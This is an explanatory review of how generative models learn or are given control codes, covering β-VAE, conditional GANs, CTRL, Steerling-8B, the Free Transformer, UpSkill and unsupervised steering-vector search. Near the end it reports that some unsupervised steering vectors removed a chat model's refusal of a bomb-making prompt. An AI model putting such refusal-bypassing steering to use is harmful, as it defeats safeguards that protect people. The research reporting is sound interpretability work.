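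Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested how much β-VAE's restricted encoder matters by replacing its distribution with a more flexible one that can express correlated errors, keeping the rest of the model the same. Disentanglement scores fell on all five metrics and both image collections. If independence were responsible for disentanglement, they should have risen, since the flexible version can match the independent prior more closely. On one metric, where 1 is perfect, the average over ten seeds dropped from 0.53 to 0.18 for rendered 3D scenes and from 0.19 to 0.10 for dSprites. Individual runs of the original β-VAE varied widely, but the consistent drop is good evidence that the restricted encoder produces much of the disentanglement.

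Simon and colleagues then turned the bias into an assumption about the data. If f is the function that turns factors into an image, they require

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for every i ≠ j.

The proof assumes that a small change in slant and a small change in thickness alter the pixels in perpendicular directions. It also assumes that every combination of factor values is possible, even if some are rare. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions on f, the factors are identifiable without labels, even when they are correlated.

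The second assumption is needed because more than one set of codes can have perpendicular effects. For example, a ball's position on a rectangular field can be given by its distances x and y from two adjacent sides, or by its distance and angle from the center. Both descriptions have perpendicular effects, but the second violates the assumption because only the angles that point to the corners are possible at the largest distances. On a round field, x and y would violate it, because only one value of y is possible at the largest x.

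Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data built to satisfy the assumptions, with three, six or nine factors. Models with and without the perpendicularity requirement fitted the data equally well, but those without it consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly.

Simon and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The theorem rules out success without assumptions, and Simon and colleagues name assumptions that suffice. Whether a given kind of data satisfies them is an open question. Superposition is a specific reason to doubt that a language model's activations do, because it prevents all the features from having perpendicular directions.

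### What can supply the missing information

Labels are the most direct remedy. If someone marks the four soup sentences for tense, "sentiment XOR tense" is obviously the wrong code. Even a few labels can help choose among trained models, and Higgins and colleagues suggested using them to set β. But labels only help with the factors that someone thought to mark.

Pairs of examples that differ in few factors can take the place of labels. "The soup tastes awful" and "The soup tastes wonderful" differ only in sentiment. Between them, the clean codes change from (0, 0) to (1, 0), while the mixed codes change from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A training rule that penalizes unnecessary changes would therefore favour the clean codes without anyone naming the factor. A pair that differs only in tense wouldn't help, because only one code changes in either version, so the pairs have to cover enough of the factors.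 *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) summarizes a result by Locatello and co-authors that pairs sharing some of their factors can identify the codes, apart from a rescaling of each one. The pairs must come from the data, because pairs that a model generates from its own codes, as in InfoGAN-CR, bring in no outside information. Some methods for splitting steering vectors in language models use pairs of real texts.

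Data from several environments can also distinguish the right codes from mixtures, if the factors vary differently in each environment. Suppose one review site has 80% past-tense sentences and balanced sentiment. "Sentiment XOR tense" is then 1 for 80% of the negative sentences but only 20% of the positive ones. It is no longer independent of sentiment, so we can reject the pair (sentiment, sentiment XOR tense). To reject the other mixture, (sentiment XOR tense, tense), we need a second site where sentiment is unbalanced. The training method also needs a label for the site each sentence came from. According to *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022), a 2016 result in nonlinear ICA shows that an additional variable like this label can identify the codes up to a linear transformation, under certain conditions. The codes could still be weighted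 sums of the factors, so this guarantee is weaker than full disentanglement.

Time order can serve as the additional variable. If slant varies more than thickness in one part of a video, the rotated codes from the first example become correlated there. If slant has a variance of 2 and thickness a variance of 1, the covariance of the rotated codes is ½(2 − 1) = 0.5. Neighbouring frames also resemble the pairs above when most factors don't change between them.

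Sparsity needs no extra observations, only an assumption about how factors act. In the soup sentences, sentiment changes only the adjective and tense changes only the verb. The first mixed code changes both words, so a preference for codes that affect few words would select the clean pair. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) proves that several conditions of this kind, including sparsity, identify groups of factors regardless of how the factors are distributed. The assumption is less plausible for a property such as politeness, which can affect every word of a sentence. Sparse autoencoders rely on a different kind of sparsity, in which few features are active in any one text, and two training runs may still find different features.

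## What happens when text generators are trained on named control codes?

Labels specify in advance which factor each code stands for, so nobody has to work that out after training. But changing a code can still change other properties of the text, either because they are correlated with the labelled factor in the training data or because the training objective doesn't keep them constant.

### Conditional GANs

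Two years before InfoGAN, Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, built a GAN in which both networks receive a label y. The generator turns noise and a label into an image. The discriminator takes an image and a label, and estimates the probability that the image is a real example with that label. The objective otherwise stays the same:

min_G max_D E[log D(x | y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | y) | y))].

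A generator that ignores its label and draws perfect digits no longer gets the lowest possible score, −log 4 ≈ −1.39. When the label is 7, only one in ten of its images is a seven, and the discriminator can reject the rest with certainty. For the sevens, the best discriminator outputs 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91. The resulting score is about −0.34, and the generator can reach the minimum only by drawing the digit on the label. *Bidirectional Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) explains that the generator has to use the label to fool the discriminator.

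Mirza and Osindero's network generated MNIST digits on request, but it scored lower than the ordinary GAN on a standard estimate of how well a model fits the data (132 against 225, where higher is better). They called their results "extremely preliminary".

Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gave the label to the generator only and made the discriminator predict it. Both networks train to raise

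L_C = E[log P(c | real image)] + E[log P(c | generated image)],

while they still compete over which images are real. The second term has the same form as InfoGAN's reward for a recoverable code, and the first requires labelled images. Without the first term, a ten-way code could match its categories to the ten digits in any of 3,628,800 orders and get the same score. With it, category 7 has to produce sevens.

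A generator can follow a code poorly even when the code's intended effect is known. Odena and colleagues trained image generators on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Quality fell as they added classes, so they trained 100 separate models on ten classes each. An image classifier recognized the intended class in 10.1% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real photographs at the same resolution.

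### Sentences with codes for sentiment and tense

A code trained on labels can also change attributes that have no labels. Suppose only sentiment is labelled in the four soup sentences. A clean generator could use an unlabelled bit n for tense, and a mixed one could use it for "sentiment XOR tense". Both generators produce past and present sentences equally often for each sentiment label, so conditional training doesn't favour either one. But in the mixed generator, flipping the sentiment code while n stays fixed also flips the tense.

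Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, criticized earlier methods for this kind of gap and tried to close it. They started from a VAE trained on about 1.4 million film-review sentences of at most 15 words. Its generator receives an unstructured code z, which covers everything without a label, and a structured code c, which has separate parts for sentiment and tense. For each part, a separate discriminator predicts the attribute from the generated sentence, and the generator is trained to make that prediction match the code it received.

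Training a generator through a discriminator is harder with text than with images. In an image GAN, the discriminator's error flows back to the generator through the pixels, which can change by tiny amounts. Words are discrete, so a sentence can't move gradually from "awful" to "wonderful". Hu and colleagues therefore fed the discriminators a "soft" sentence, in which each word is a blend of candidate words weighted by the generator's probabilities, softmax(o/τ). Here o holds the candidates' scores, and τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the top score.

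For example, suppose the only two candidate words are "wonderful", which scores 1, and "awful", which scores 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the discriminator receives the two word vectors mixed in that proportion. A small change in the generator's weights shifts the mixture slightly, so backpropagation can carry the error back to the generator. Training gradually lowers τ. At τ = 0.5 the share of "wonderful" is 0.88, and at τ = 0.1 it is over 0.9999, so the mixture is almost identical to the vector for "wonderful".

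To stop one code from changing other properties, they added an independence constraint. The VAE's encoder tries to recover z from the generated sentence, and the generator gets a penalty when it fails:

L = L_VAE + λ_c (error in recovering c) + λ_z (error in recovering z).

If flipping the sentiment code also replaced the subject of the sentence, the encoder could no longer recover the part of z that had set the subject, and the penalty would rise. But the penalty doesn't exclude the mixed generator above, because it stays at zero when an encoder can recover n by comparing the sentence's tense with its sentiment. Labelling tense as well would exclude that generator.

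Hu and colleagues could do that easily because their discriminators can learn from separate datasets and even from single words. They found no collection of sentences labelled for tense, so they used a list of 5,250 words and phrases such as "was" and "will be". For sentiment, they compared three sets of labels. They used a separate classifier, which was about 90% accurate, to check whether 30,000 generated sentences had the requested sentiment.

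| Sentiment labels | Hu and colleagues | VAE without discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| 2,837 sentences | 85.1% | 82.2% |
| 250 sentences | 70.7% | 67.9% |
| 2,700 single words | 70.1% | 66.0% |

Guessing between two sentiments would be right about 50% of the time, so training with 250 labelled sentences gave real but unreliable control over sentiment. The evidence for tense control is a set of examples, with no accuracy figure. In one, "this is one of the outstanding thrillers" became "this will be one of the great thrillers", so changing the tense also replaced an adjective.

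The evidence for the independence constraint also consists of examples. With the constraint, "the film is strictly routine!" became "the film is full of imagination," which keeps the same subject. Without it, "the acting is bad" became "the movie is so much fun," which changes the subject from the acting to the movie. Nobody counted how often each outcome occurred. Hu and colleagues also printed failures in which unrelated properties changed or the sentence made no sense.

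### Codes as the first token

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, dropped the discriminators. Their model, with 1.63 billion parameters, was the largest publicly released language model at the time. It learned to predict the next token in the ordinary way, but every training sequence began with a token that named its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. In place of the plain probability of a text x, the model learns

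p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …,

where c is the control code. Since the model trains on real text and never has to judge its own output, the problem of passing errors through discrete words doesn't arise. To use a code, someone puts it in front of the prompt. After "A knife", the Horror code led to a stabbing, and the Reviews code led to a verdict on a kitchen tool with a rating of 4.0.

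Keskar and colleagues took these codes from metadata that comes with the text, so they needed no annotators. They could also combine codes. For example, "Reviews" followed by "Rating: 1.0" produced complaints. Web addresses worked as codes too, because many training documents began with their own address. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush when the year in the address was 2007, Obama when it was 2014 and Trump when it was 2018. Keskar and colleagues illustrated this control with sample texts but didn't measure how often it worked.

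However, a source combines several factors. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 texts from a review site and 1,000 from an encyclopedia, divided as follows.

| Source | Food, chatty | Food, formal | History, chatty | History, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review site | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| Encyclopedia | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |

Switching from the review-site code to the encyclopedia code lowers the share of texts about food from 90% to 10% and the share of chatty texts from 80% to 10%. Someone who wants formal writing about food gets it 18% of the time with the review-site code and 9% of the time with the encyclopedia code.

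More training won't separate the two factors, because a code that changed only the style would fit the data worse. If the model wrote about food half the time under both codes, its loss from predicting the topic would be 0.37 nats higher per text. In this respect a source label is worse than InfoGAN's codes, for which the clean and mixed solutions scored equally well on the training objective.

A prompt that fixes the topic can help. If the text has to begin with "The soup", the topic is food under either code, and switching the code then lowers the share of chatty texts from 80% to 10%, as intended. Separate labels for topic and style would help more, because the model would then learn what formal food writing looks like from the 270 examples it has, even though the combination is fairly rare. But unlabeled properties, such as length or layout, would still vary with whichever label they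 tend to occur with.

In CTRL, a control code that someone might choose for its topic also affected the format of the text. When Keskar and colleagues combined the code for a diet forum with a translation prompt, the model wrote several English and German lines that formed a coherent passage. With the translation code itself, successive lines were unrelated. The researchers traced the difference to the training data, where the diet posts ran over several lines and the translation data consisted of shuffled single lines.

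Keskar and colleagues also used the model with Bayes' rule to rank the sources most likely to contain a given sentence. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions. Without the full stop, it was a forum for simple explanations. They warned that the model learns only correlations between cultural associations and sources, not whether those associations are true.

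### Steerling-8B: named concepts inside the model

Steerling-8B, a 2026 language model from Guide Labs, uses named codes within its computation rather than in the prompt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical paper, describes the model. It is a diffusion language model, which writes text in blocks by filling in masked tokens. Its design derives from concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts alone.

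Between the last layer and the comparison with the vocabulary, Steerling has a concept module that splits the activation h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Each kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a named concept is present, and Kᵢ is that concept's learned direction. The uⱼ and Uⱼ play the same roles for a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and the residual ε is whatever remains. Since the final comparison is a dot product, each candidate token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

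The parts add up to h exactly because the residual, ε, is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so they would do so for any concept directions. How much the named part contributes is more important. To keep the residual small, training randomly drops it so that the model can't rely on it. Madsen and colleagues measure success by the share of the scores that comes from the concept module, but they count unnamed concepts as part of the module. If named concepts contributed 1 to a token's score, unnamed concepts 8 and the residual 1, their measure would be 90%, although only 10% of the score would come from named concepts.

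The named concepts get their meaning from machine-made labels. A language model tagged 44 million passages, a clustering program grouped the tags, and a language model named the groups. Filtering and merging the groups, then adding some hand-listed categories such as tone, produced 33,732 named concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus.

In a small blind test covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted a list of typical words. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The assignment of concepts to passages looks weaker, since a language model rated the relevance of the smaller model's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

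A label covers a whole passage, usually around 150 tokens, but the model computes kᵢ for each token. Training therefore combines the token values into the probability that at least one token expresses the concept. If three tokens have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the passage gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, and the training loss compares this with the label. The unnamed concepts have no labels and are trained to reproduce what the named concepts leave out of h. A penalty discourages linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts, each taken as a whole.

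No such penalty separates one named concept from another. If "tenancy law" and "formal tone" occurred only together, the model would always add both directions at once. Only their sum would affect its predictions, so any way of dividing that sum between them would fit equally well. In real data the two would sometimes occur apart, but the division might then depend on only a handful of such passages.

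Madsen and colleagues also say that the module avoids superposition by construction, because each concept has its own direction. But activations in models of this size usually have only a few thousand coordinates, so 33,732 directions still have to overlap.

### Steering by name

To steer Steerling towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues scale the concept's direction to unit length and add a multiple of it to the activations of the masked tokens, at every layer from a chosen one onward. They argue that this works better than ordinary steering vectors because the model already uses the direction, so nobody has to estimate it. The argument is strongest at the concept module, where the model uses the direction. Nothing in the training objective makes that direction represent the same concept in earlier layers.

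Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress that concept made publishing words less likely, but it also promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", whose vectors happened to point the other way. The fix was to lower only the scores of tokens that align with the concept.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a post from the developer, Guide Labs, reports a steering test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, judged by a language model. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371, a loss of about 16%. The quality score can exceed 1, so these scores are not percentages, and the combined score of 0.997 does not mean the results were nearly perfect. The results suggest that the named controls move text towards their concepts, but the judge rated only the target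 concept and the quality of the text, so the test didn't measure what else changed.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found much less control in an outside test, *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Steerling 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, and set the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to fixed values. Among the cases written by physicians, the best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Doing the same with random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. The difference between the hazard-related and random concepts was not statistically significant.

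This result calls for caution. Before any steering, Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could hardly tell them apart. It is a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues edited activations only in the concept module, whereas Guide Labs adds directions across many layers.

The best setting switched the hazard concepts off. Since 99.92% of concept activations were already below 0.01, this can't have changed much inside the model, yet 42 answers changed. Some of those changes may be due to randomness, because Basu and colleagues mention deterministic decoding for two of the other methods they tested but not for this one. Their result is evidence against the idea that editing a few named activations will correct a model's mistakes. It doesn't show whether Guide Labs' own procedure changes one concept at a time.

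### Leakage and unlisted concepts

Even a well-labelled concept can encode information beyond its label, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose the model sets "sports" to 0.8 in passages about men's matches and 0.9 in passages about women's. The label is 1 in both cases, so the concept loss is small (−ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11). If the difference helps to predict words such as "he" and "she", the reduction in language-modelling loss can outweigh the concept loss. A user who raised "sports" from 0.8 to 0.9 would then also change the players' gender.

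To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaces the predicted activations with the true labels at the start of training, so they can't carry extra information in the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. But the finished model has to run on its own predictions, so Guide Labs substitutes the labels less often as training goes on, and leakage becomes possible again.

The other limit is the list of named concepts. About 33,600 of them concern content and only about 80 concern tone, so a factor such as the tense of the soup sentences has a named control only if the labelling pipeline happened to produce one. A listed concept can also be too general to be of much use. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports an experiment with 45 medical prompts that used Steerling's concepts to explain how the model's behaviour changed after it received worked examples. The largest shifts were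 in generic reasoning and procedural concepts, not medical ones.

Whatever the list leaves out goes to the unnamed concepts or the residual. The reconstruction loss constrains only the weighted sum of the unnamed concepts, not what each one means, so someone has to work out their meanings after training, as with InfoGAN's codes.

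## Can a language model learn or reveal codes without labels, as InfoGAN does?

InfoGAN needed an extra loss term because a GAN can produce realistic images while ignoring its code. The problem is worse for language models, because the preceding words already predict much of what comes next. To get around it, some researchers train a language model to use an unlabelled code, while others search a trained model for directions that change its behaviour. Both approaches have produced controls with obvious effects, such as switching the output to Spanish, but a single control often changes several properties.

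### Posterior collapse

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) tried to give a sentence generator a code for global properties such as topic and style. They trained a VAE whose encoder reads a sentence and outputs a code z, and whose decoder writes the sentence one word at a time from z and the preceding words. In almost every run, the encoder learned to output the same distribution, the prior, for every sentence. The KL term was then zero, z contained no information about the sentence, and the decoder worked as an ordinary language model. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

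The soup sentences show why the VAE's objective allows it. Suppose all four are equally common. A decoder that ignores the code can give each a probability of ¼, for an average log-probability of −ln 4 ≈ −1.39 and a KL term of zero. If an on–off code stores the sentiment, the decoder only has to predict the tense, and the log-probability rises to −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. But storing that bit raises the KL term to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which the objective subtracts, so the total is still −1.39.

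Training favours ignoring the code, even though the objective doesn't. Early on, the code is mostly noise, and the decoder improves faster by learning from the preceding words. Bowman and colleagues explain that once the decoder ignores the code, hardly any gradient reaches the encoder, so the encoder barely changes. Early image VAEs avoided this because their decoders predicted each pixel separately and could coordinate the pixels only through the code.

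InfoGAN's extra term would favor using the code over ignoring it, when the two otherwise score equally, by adding a reward of λ ln 2 if the code reveals the sentiment. Bowman and colleagues instead set the weight of the KL term, which penalizes using the code, to zero at the start of training and gradually raised it to 1. They also weakened the decoder by replacing some of the preceding words with a blank token, which made z more useful for predicting the next word.

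These remedies had a small effect on a standard collection of news text. The KL term averaged 2 nats per sentence, and the VAE's total loss was 101 nats, compared with 100 for an ordinary language model. When the decoder couldn't see any of the preceding words, the KL term rose to 15 nats and the VAE did better than an equally restricted language model (125 nats against 135). The encoder apparently stored only what the decoder couldn't get from the preceding words.

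*Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models* (2019) describes another remedy, called free bits, which replaces the KL term with max(r, KL). The code can then carry r nats without increasing the penalty. According to *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023), later work found that combining such a threshold with a gradual increase in the KL weight was the most effective fix.

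Free bits only encourage the model to use a code. On the soup sentences, they reward codes for sentiment, tense and "sentiment XOR tense" equally.

### The Free Transformer

Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, gave a modern language model unlabelled codes and trained versions with up to 8 billion parameters. He motivates the design with the example of a model that writes film reviews. Nothing in an ordinary model sets in advance whether a review will be positive, so the model has to infer this from the words it has already written.

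Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and each opinion word matches the review's sentiment 90% of the time. The next opinion word is positive with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after one positive word, and 0.89 after two. A model with a code for sentiment could give words that match the code a probability of 0.9 from the first word, and would be less likely to switch sentiment after a single word that doesn't match.

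The Free Transformer adds a 16-bit code for each token halfway through the layers. During training, an encoder sees the whole text and chooses the codes. When the model writes, the program draws each code at random from the 65,536 possible values. Training adds the penalty

(1/T) Σₜ max(0, KLₜ − κ),

where T is the number of tokens, KLₜ is the information cost of the code at token t, and κ is the free allowance per token.

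Fleuret trained a small version on artificial strings to see what the codes would store. Each string had 64 characters, mostly underscores, with a block of eight identical letters at a random position. Random exclamation marks replaced about one character in sixteen. The prompt gave the letter, so the model had to choose only the position and the exclamation marks. He then generated several strings from the same codes and looked at what they shared.

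| Free allowance per character | Allowance for 64 characters | What the codes determined |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | 1 bit | almost nothing |
| 1/8 bit | 8 bits | position of the block |
| 1 bit | 64 bits | position and exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | 512 bits | the entire string, with incorrect output |

The block has 57 possible positions, so its position takes log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8 bits, and the exclamation marks take about 22 more. An allowance of 8 bits per string therefore covers the position but not the exclamation marks, which fits the pattern in the table.

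The last row shows the opposite failure to posterior collapse. The encoder copies the text into the codes, and the decoder learns to copy it from them. When the program draws codes at random, they contain no text to copy. The full-size models failed in the same way at 4 bits per token. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model needed about 2.6 bits per token to predict its training text, so 4 bits per token were enough to encode the text itself.

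At half a bit per token, the codes improved some benchmark scores. After training on a trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter version solved 29.9% of the problems in a programming benchmark, compared with 26.8% for an ordinary model with the same training settings. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 62.3%, compared with 59.2%. Several other scores barely changed or fell slightly. The encoder added about 3% to the computation needed for training.

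These results show that a large language model can use an unlabelled code without getting worse. They don't show that any part of the code can be used to control a particular feature of the text, because Fleuret examined what the codes stored only for the artificial strings. Even in those strings, the position of the block depended on the codes for many characters together, and nothing in the training objective would make the model store the position in a separate bit.

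Other recent models generate the code itself by diffusion. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trains an encoder to compress a frozen language model's activations into codes, a diffusion model to generate such codes, and a decoder to turn them back into activations and then tokens. During training, the decoder receives slightly noisy codes. *DiLaDiff* (2026) also generates codes by removing noise, and its network receives its own previous estimate as an extra input. As with the VAE, accurate reconstruction doesn't make each coordinate of the code stand for one factor.

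### UpSkill: InfoGAN's objective in reinforcement learning

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies mutual information to language models to make their repeated attempts at a problem more varied. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This raises the accuracy of a single attempt but makes repeated attempts more alike. For example, a model that gives "yes" a 70% chance of being right and "no" 30% earns the most reward by always answering "yes". With two attempts, it would do better to give each answer once.

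UpSkill puts a short prefix such as "Strategy 3 |" in front of the question. The number z is the code. During training, the program draws it at random from 1 to N, usually with N = 5. If x is the question and y the model's answer, the mutual information between answer and code is

I(y; z | x) = E[log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)],

where p(y | x) is the average of p(y | x, z′) over all N codes. The first term is high when an answer is likely under its own code, and subtracting the second makes answers that are likely under every code worth little.

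Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.08 under strategy 1 and 0.02 under each of the other four. The average is 0.032, so the answer earns a reward of ln(0.08/0.032) ≈ 0.92. InfoGAN's formula gives the same number. By Bayes' rule, the probability of strategy 1 given the answer is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5, and ln 0.5 + ln 5 ≈ 0.92. InfoGAN needed the network Q to estimate this probability, but UpSkill can calculate it directly because a language model can compute the probability of any text under each strategy.

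In practice, UpSkill adds up a reward for each token:

r_MI = Σₜ log [ p(yₜ | x, z, y₍<t₎) / p̄(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ],

where y₍<t₎ is the answer so far and p̄ is the plain average of the token's probability over the N codes. The combined reward is

r = r_correct − β Δ_KL + α r_MI.

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. For each question, the program picks a code, generates several answers and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

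### Results on arithmetic and word problems

The first test used a tiny transformer that receives three digits and has to combine two of them to make the third. Given 2, 3 and 6, it could write 2 × 3 or 6 ÷ 3. Shah and colleagues measured pass@1, the average accuracy over the five codes, and pass@5, the share of problems that at least one code solves.

Without the mutual-information term, pass@1 and pass@5 both ended at 0.793, because the model gave practically the same answer whatever the code. With the term, pass@5 rose to 0.897 and pass@1 fell to 0.390. The model favoured different operators under different codes. Under code 5, for example, it tried only division and remainders, with large numbers. Answers under a code like that are usually wrong, but they sometimes solve a problem that the other four codes miss.

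However, Shah and colleagues got better results with a simpler change, training the same small model with the KL penalty and no mutual-information term. That model's pass@5 was between 0.927 and 0.944 in four settings, and its pass@1 was above 0.9. Adding the mutual-information term lowered pass@5 in all four settings. The term helped on average only when they started from a weaker model, so much of its benefit in the first comparison may come from preventing a collapse that the KL penalty also prevents.

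The second test used three existing models and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. None of these runs used the KL penalty. The table gives pass@5 on 500 new problems, with the change from the base model in percentage points.

| Model | Base model | Correctness reward only | With mutual-information term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.0% | 89.8% (+3.8) | 93.0% (+7.0) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90.4% | 93.2% (+2.8) | 94.0% (+3.6) |
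| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 70.4% | 75.6% (+5.2) | 60.6% (−9.8) |

Each trained model's figure comes from the best of several runs, and Shah and colleagues left out runs that had clearly collapsed. For Llama, the last two columns differ by only four problems out of 500, and pass@1 was lower with the term, at 78.0% against 84.2%. For Qwen, the difference is 16 problems, and pass@1 also rose, from 58.5% to 64.7%. The smallest model did worse with the term in every run that also rewarded correctness. Fine-tuning it often led to endless repetition of a word or phrase.

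The result closest to InfoGAN came from training Qwen on the mutual-information reward alone, without telling it which answers were correct. Its pass@5 still rose from 86.0% to 91.2%. But training often collapsed if it ran too long, and the 91.2% comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

Using ten or twenty codes did not improve pass@k. Shah and colleagues suggest that many of these problems can be solved in only one or two broad ways, which left nothing useful for the extra codes to represent. The benefit also did not extend to programming problems, where the Llama model with the term solved 68.3% in five attempts and the base model solved 72.6%.

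### What the strategies were

Shah and colleagues read the answers one Llama model gave under each code. Code 1's answers were often self-referential and chaotic, and only 54.6% were correct. Code 2 produced clean step-by-step solutions, and code 5 produced similar ones. Code 3's answers usually began by repeating the problem, and code 4's were long-winded. Accuracy for codes 2 to 5 was between 72.2% and 79.2%. In a Qwen model, the differences between codes included answering in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax.

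These modes are recognizable, but most change how an answer is presented rather than how the problem is solved. In one published example, the model works out how much laundry three people do under two different codes. With one code it divides 400 by 4 directly, and with the other it first writes 4D = 400 and then divides. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that differences between tokens tend to reflect formatting or paraphrasing. They tried to reward differences in meaning by comparing embeddings (vectors that represent the content of a text), but this often made training unstable.

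The mutual information objective gives little reason to expect the answers to differ much. Five equally likely codes contain ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats of uncertainty, so the mutual information between code and answer can't exceed 1.61 nats, however long the answer is. A single token can provide all 1.61 nats. If each strategy always opens with its own word, such as "First" or "Okay", that word identifies the code, and the five answers could be identical from the second word onwards.

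The token-level reward doesn't follow this limit exactly, although Shah and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the mutual information. It weights all five codes equally at every token, even when earlier tokens have already revealed the code, so it can add ln 5 again for each new distinctive token. Two Qwen runs averaged a reward of 8.05 over their last 100 training steps, which is five times ln 5. Five fully distinctive tokens would give this total, but many partly distinctive ones could too.

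A higher reward also didn't mean better results. Those two runs reached a pass@5 of 91.2% and 91.6%, while the best Qwen run reached 93.0% with an average reward of only 0.43. The best Llama run's average reward was −0.57, so its codes probably weren't very distinct by the end. But in two runs that Shah and colleagues followed through training, over 60% of the improvement came while the reward was rising sharply.

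They also prove that more mutual information guarantees a larger gain in pass@k, under certain assumptions. Using different strategies can raise pass@k even when the average success rate stays the same. If two attempts each succeed with probability 0.5, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If one strategy succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, at least one succeeds 91% of the time. But the proof assumes that strategies which produce different text also differ in how often they succeed. Strategies that differ only in their opening word break this assumption, and the reward is least useful in these cases.

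### Why one code separates modes without separating factors

Even if z changed deeper properties, it would not be disentangled, because each of its values selects a whole way of answering, with its own language, length and layout. If code 2 gives short English answers and code 4 gives long Spanish ones, switching between them changes both language and length. A user can't use z to get short Spanish answers unless another code happens to produce them.

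Suppose a model with a single four-way code writes only the four soup sentences. It can assign one sentence to each value and reach the maximum mutual information of ln 4, but no assignment gives a separate control for tense. To change only the tense, a user has to know which two values share the current sentiment.

InfoGAN's digit generator avoided this by having three separate codes. A version of UpSkill could likewise put two on–off codes in the prefix, making a separate control for tense possible. But the objective still wouldn't score the clean pair of codes higher than a mixed pair.

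### Searching a frozen model for steering vectors

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for controls without labels and without changing the model's weights. Their method adds a vector θ to the activations at an early layer, such as layer 6, and measures how much the activations change at a later one, such as layer 10. For a single prompt, it looks for a vector that maximizes

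Σₜ ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)‖ᵖ, subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where hₜ(θ) is the later activation at token t with the vector added and hₜ(0) is the activation without it. A larger p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Each search starts from a random vector and follows the gradient to a local maximum, and different starting points can lead to different vectors. Mack and Turner often also required the vectors to be perpendicular to one another.

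The length R has to be fixed because a longer vector generally causes a bigger change, whatever its direction. If R is too small, the text hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of Mack and Turner's examples, there was a range in between where the text stayed fluent but its content changed. Random vectors of the same length usually led only to rephrasing, if they changed anything. Mack and Turner take this as evidence that the learned vectors point in directions the later layers use.

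One experiment used Qwen-1.8B, a small model, with a prompt that led it to answer arithmetic questions immediately, such as finding a × b when a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. Without steering, the model answered 11% of similar questions correctly. Of 32 steering vectors trained on a single prompt, seven made the model write out its reasoning, and one of these raised accuracy on questions with other numbers to 63%. The search for vectors used no correct answers or examples of written-out reasoning, so the vector revealed an ability the model already had.

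A second experiment used a larger chat model and a prompt asking how to make a bomb. Most of the 32 vectors only reworded the refusal. Two removed it, and another two made the model answer as if the question were about the games Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft. The game vectors also worked on other questions. With the Minecraft vector, the model answered "How can I mine for diamonds?" by talking about pickaxes and caves.

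That vector also changed more than the topic. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended raw fish, which doesn't work in Minecraft. The unsteered model correctly suggested bones when Mack and Turner asked it about taming a wolf in Minecraft. A vector that changed only the topic would have left this knowledge intact.

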